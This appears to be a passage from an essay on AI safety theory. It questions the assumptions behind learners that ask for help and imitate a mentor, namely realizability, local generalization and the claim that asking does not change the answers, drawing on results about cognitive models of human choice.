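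Some guarantees require the hypothesis class to contain the truth. When answers are random, this means one hypothesis must give exactly the right probabilities for every question. Cognitive models clearly do not meet this standard, since Centaur beat them in nearly every experiment. Centaur does not either, because it produces unrealistic sequences of choices and did worse than a simpler model on card sorting.

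Local generalization assumes that copying the mentor's action on a similar input is nearly as safe as asking again. Whether this is true depends on how developers measure similarity. Adding one word to a question can reverse the safe answer, while inputs with very different wording can be closely similar. For example, the same model predicts people well in both the spaceship and magic carpet stories. Economic models transferred better because they compare lotteries by their prizes and probabilities. For most questions in ordinary language, nobody has an equally good theory of which features matter.

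The guarantees for learners that ask for help also assume that asking does not change the answer. Xie and Zhu's results suggest that it can, because people's earlier choices help to predict their later ones. If a system asks only when its hypotheses disagree, the person will also learn that every question they receive is difficult or dangerous, and may answer more cautiously than they would in ordinary work. Developers could hide the reason for asking by mixing in routine questions. But if nine out of ten questions are routine, a person who answers one question a day will answer one that the hypotheses disagree on only every ten days.
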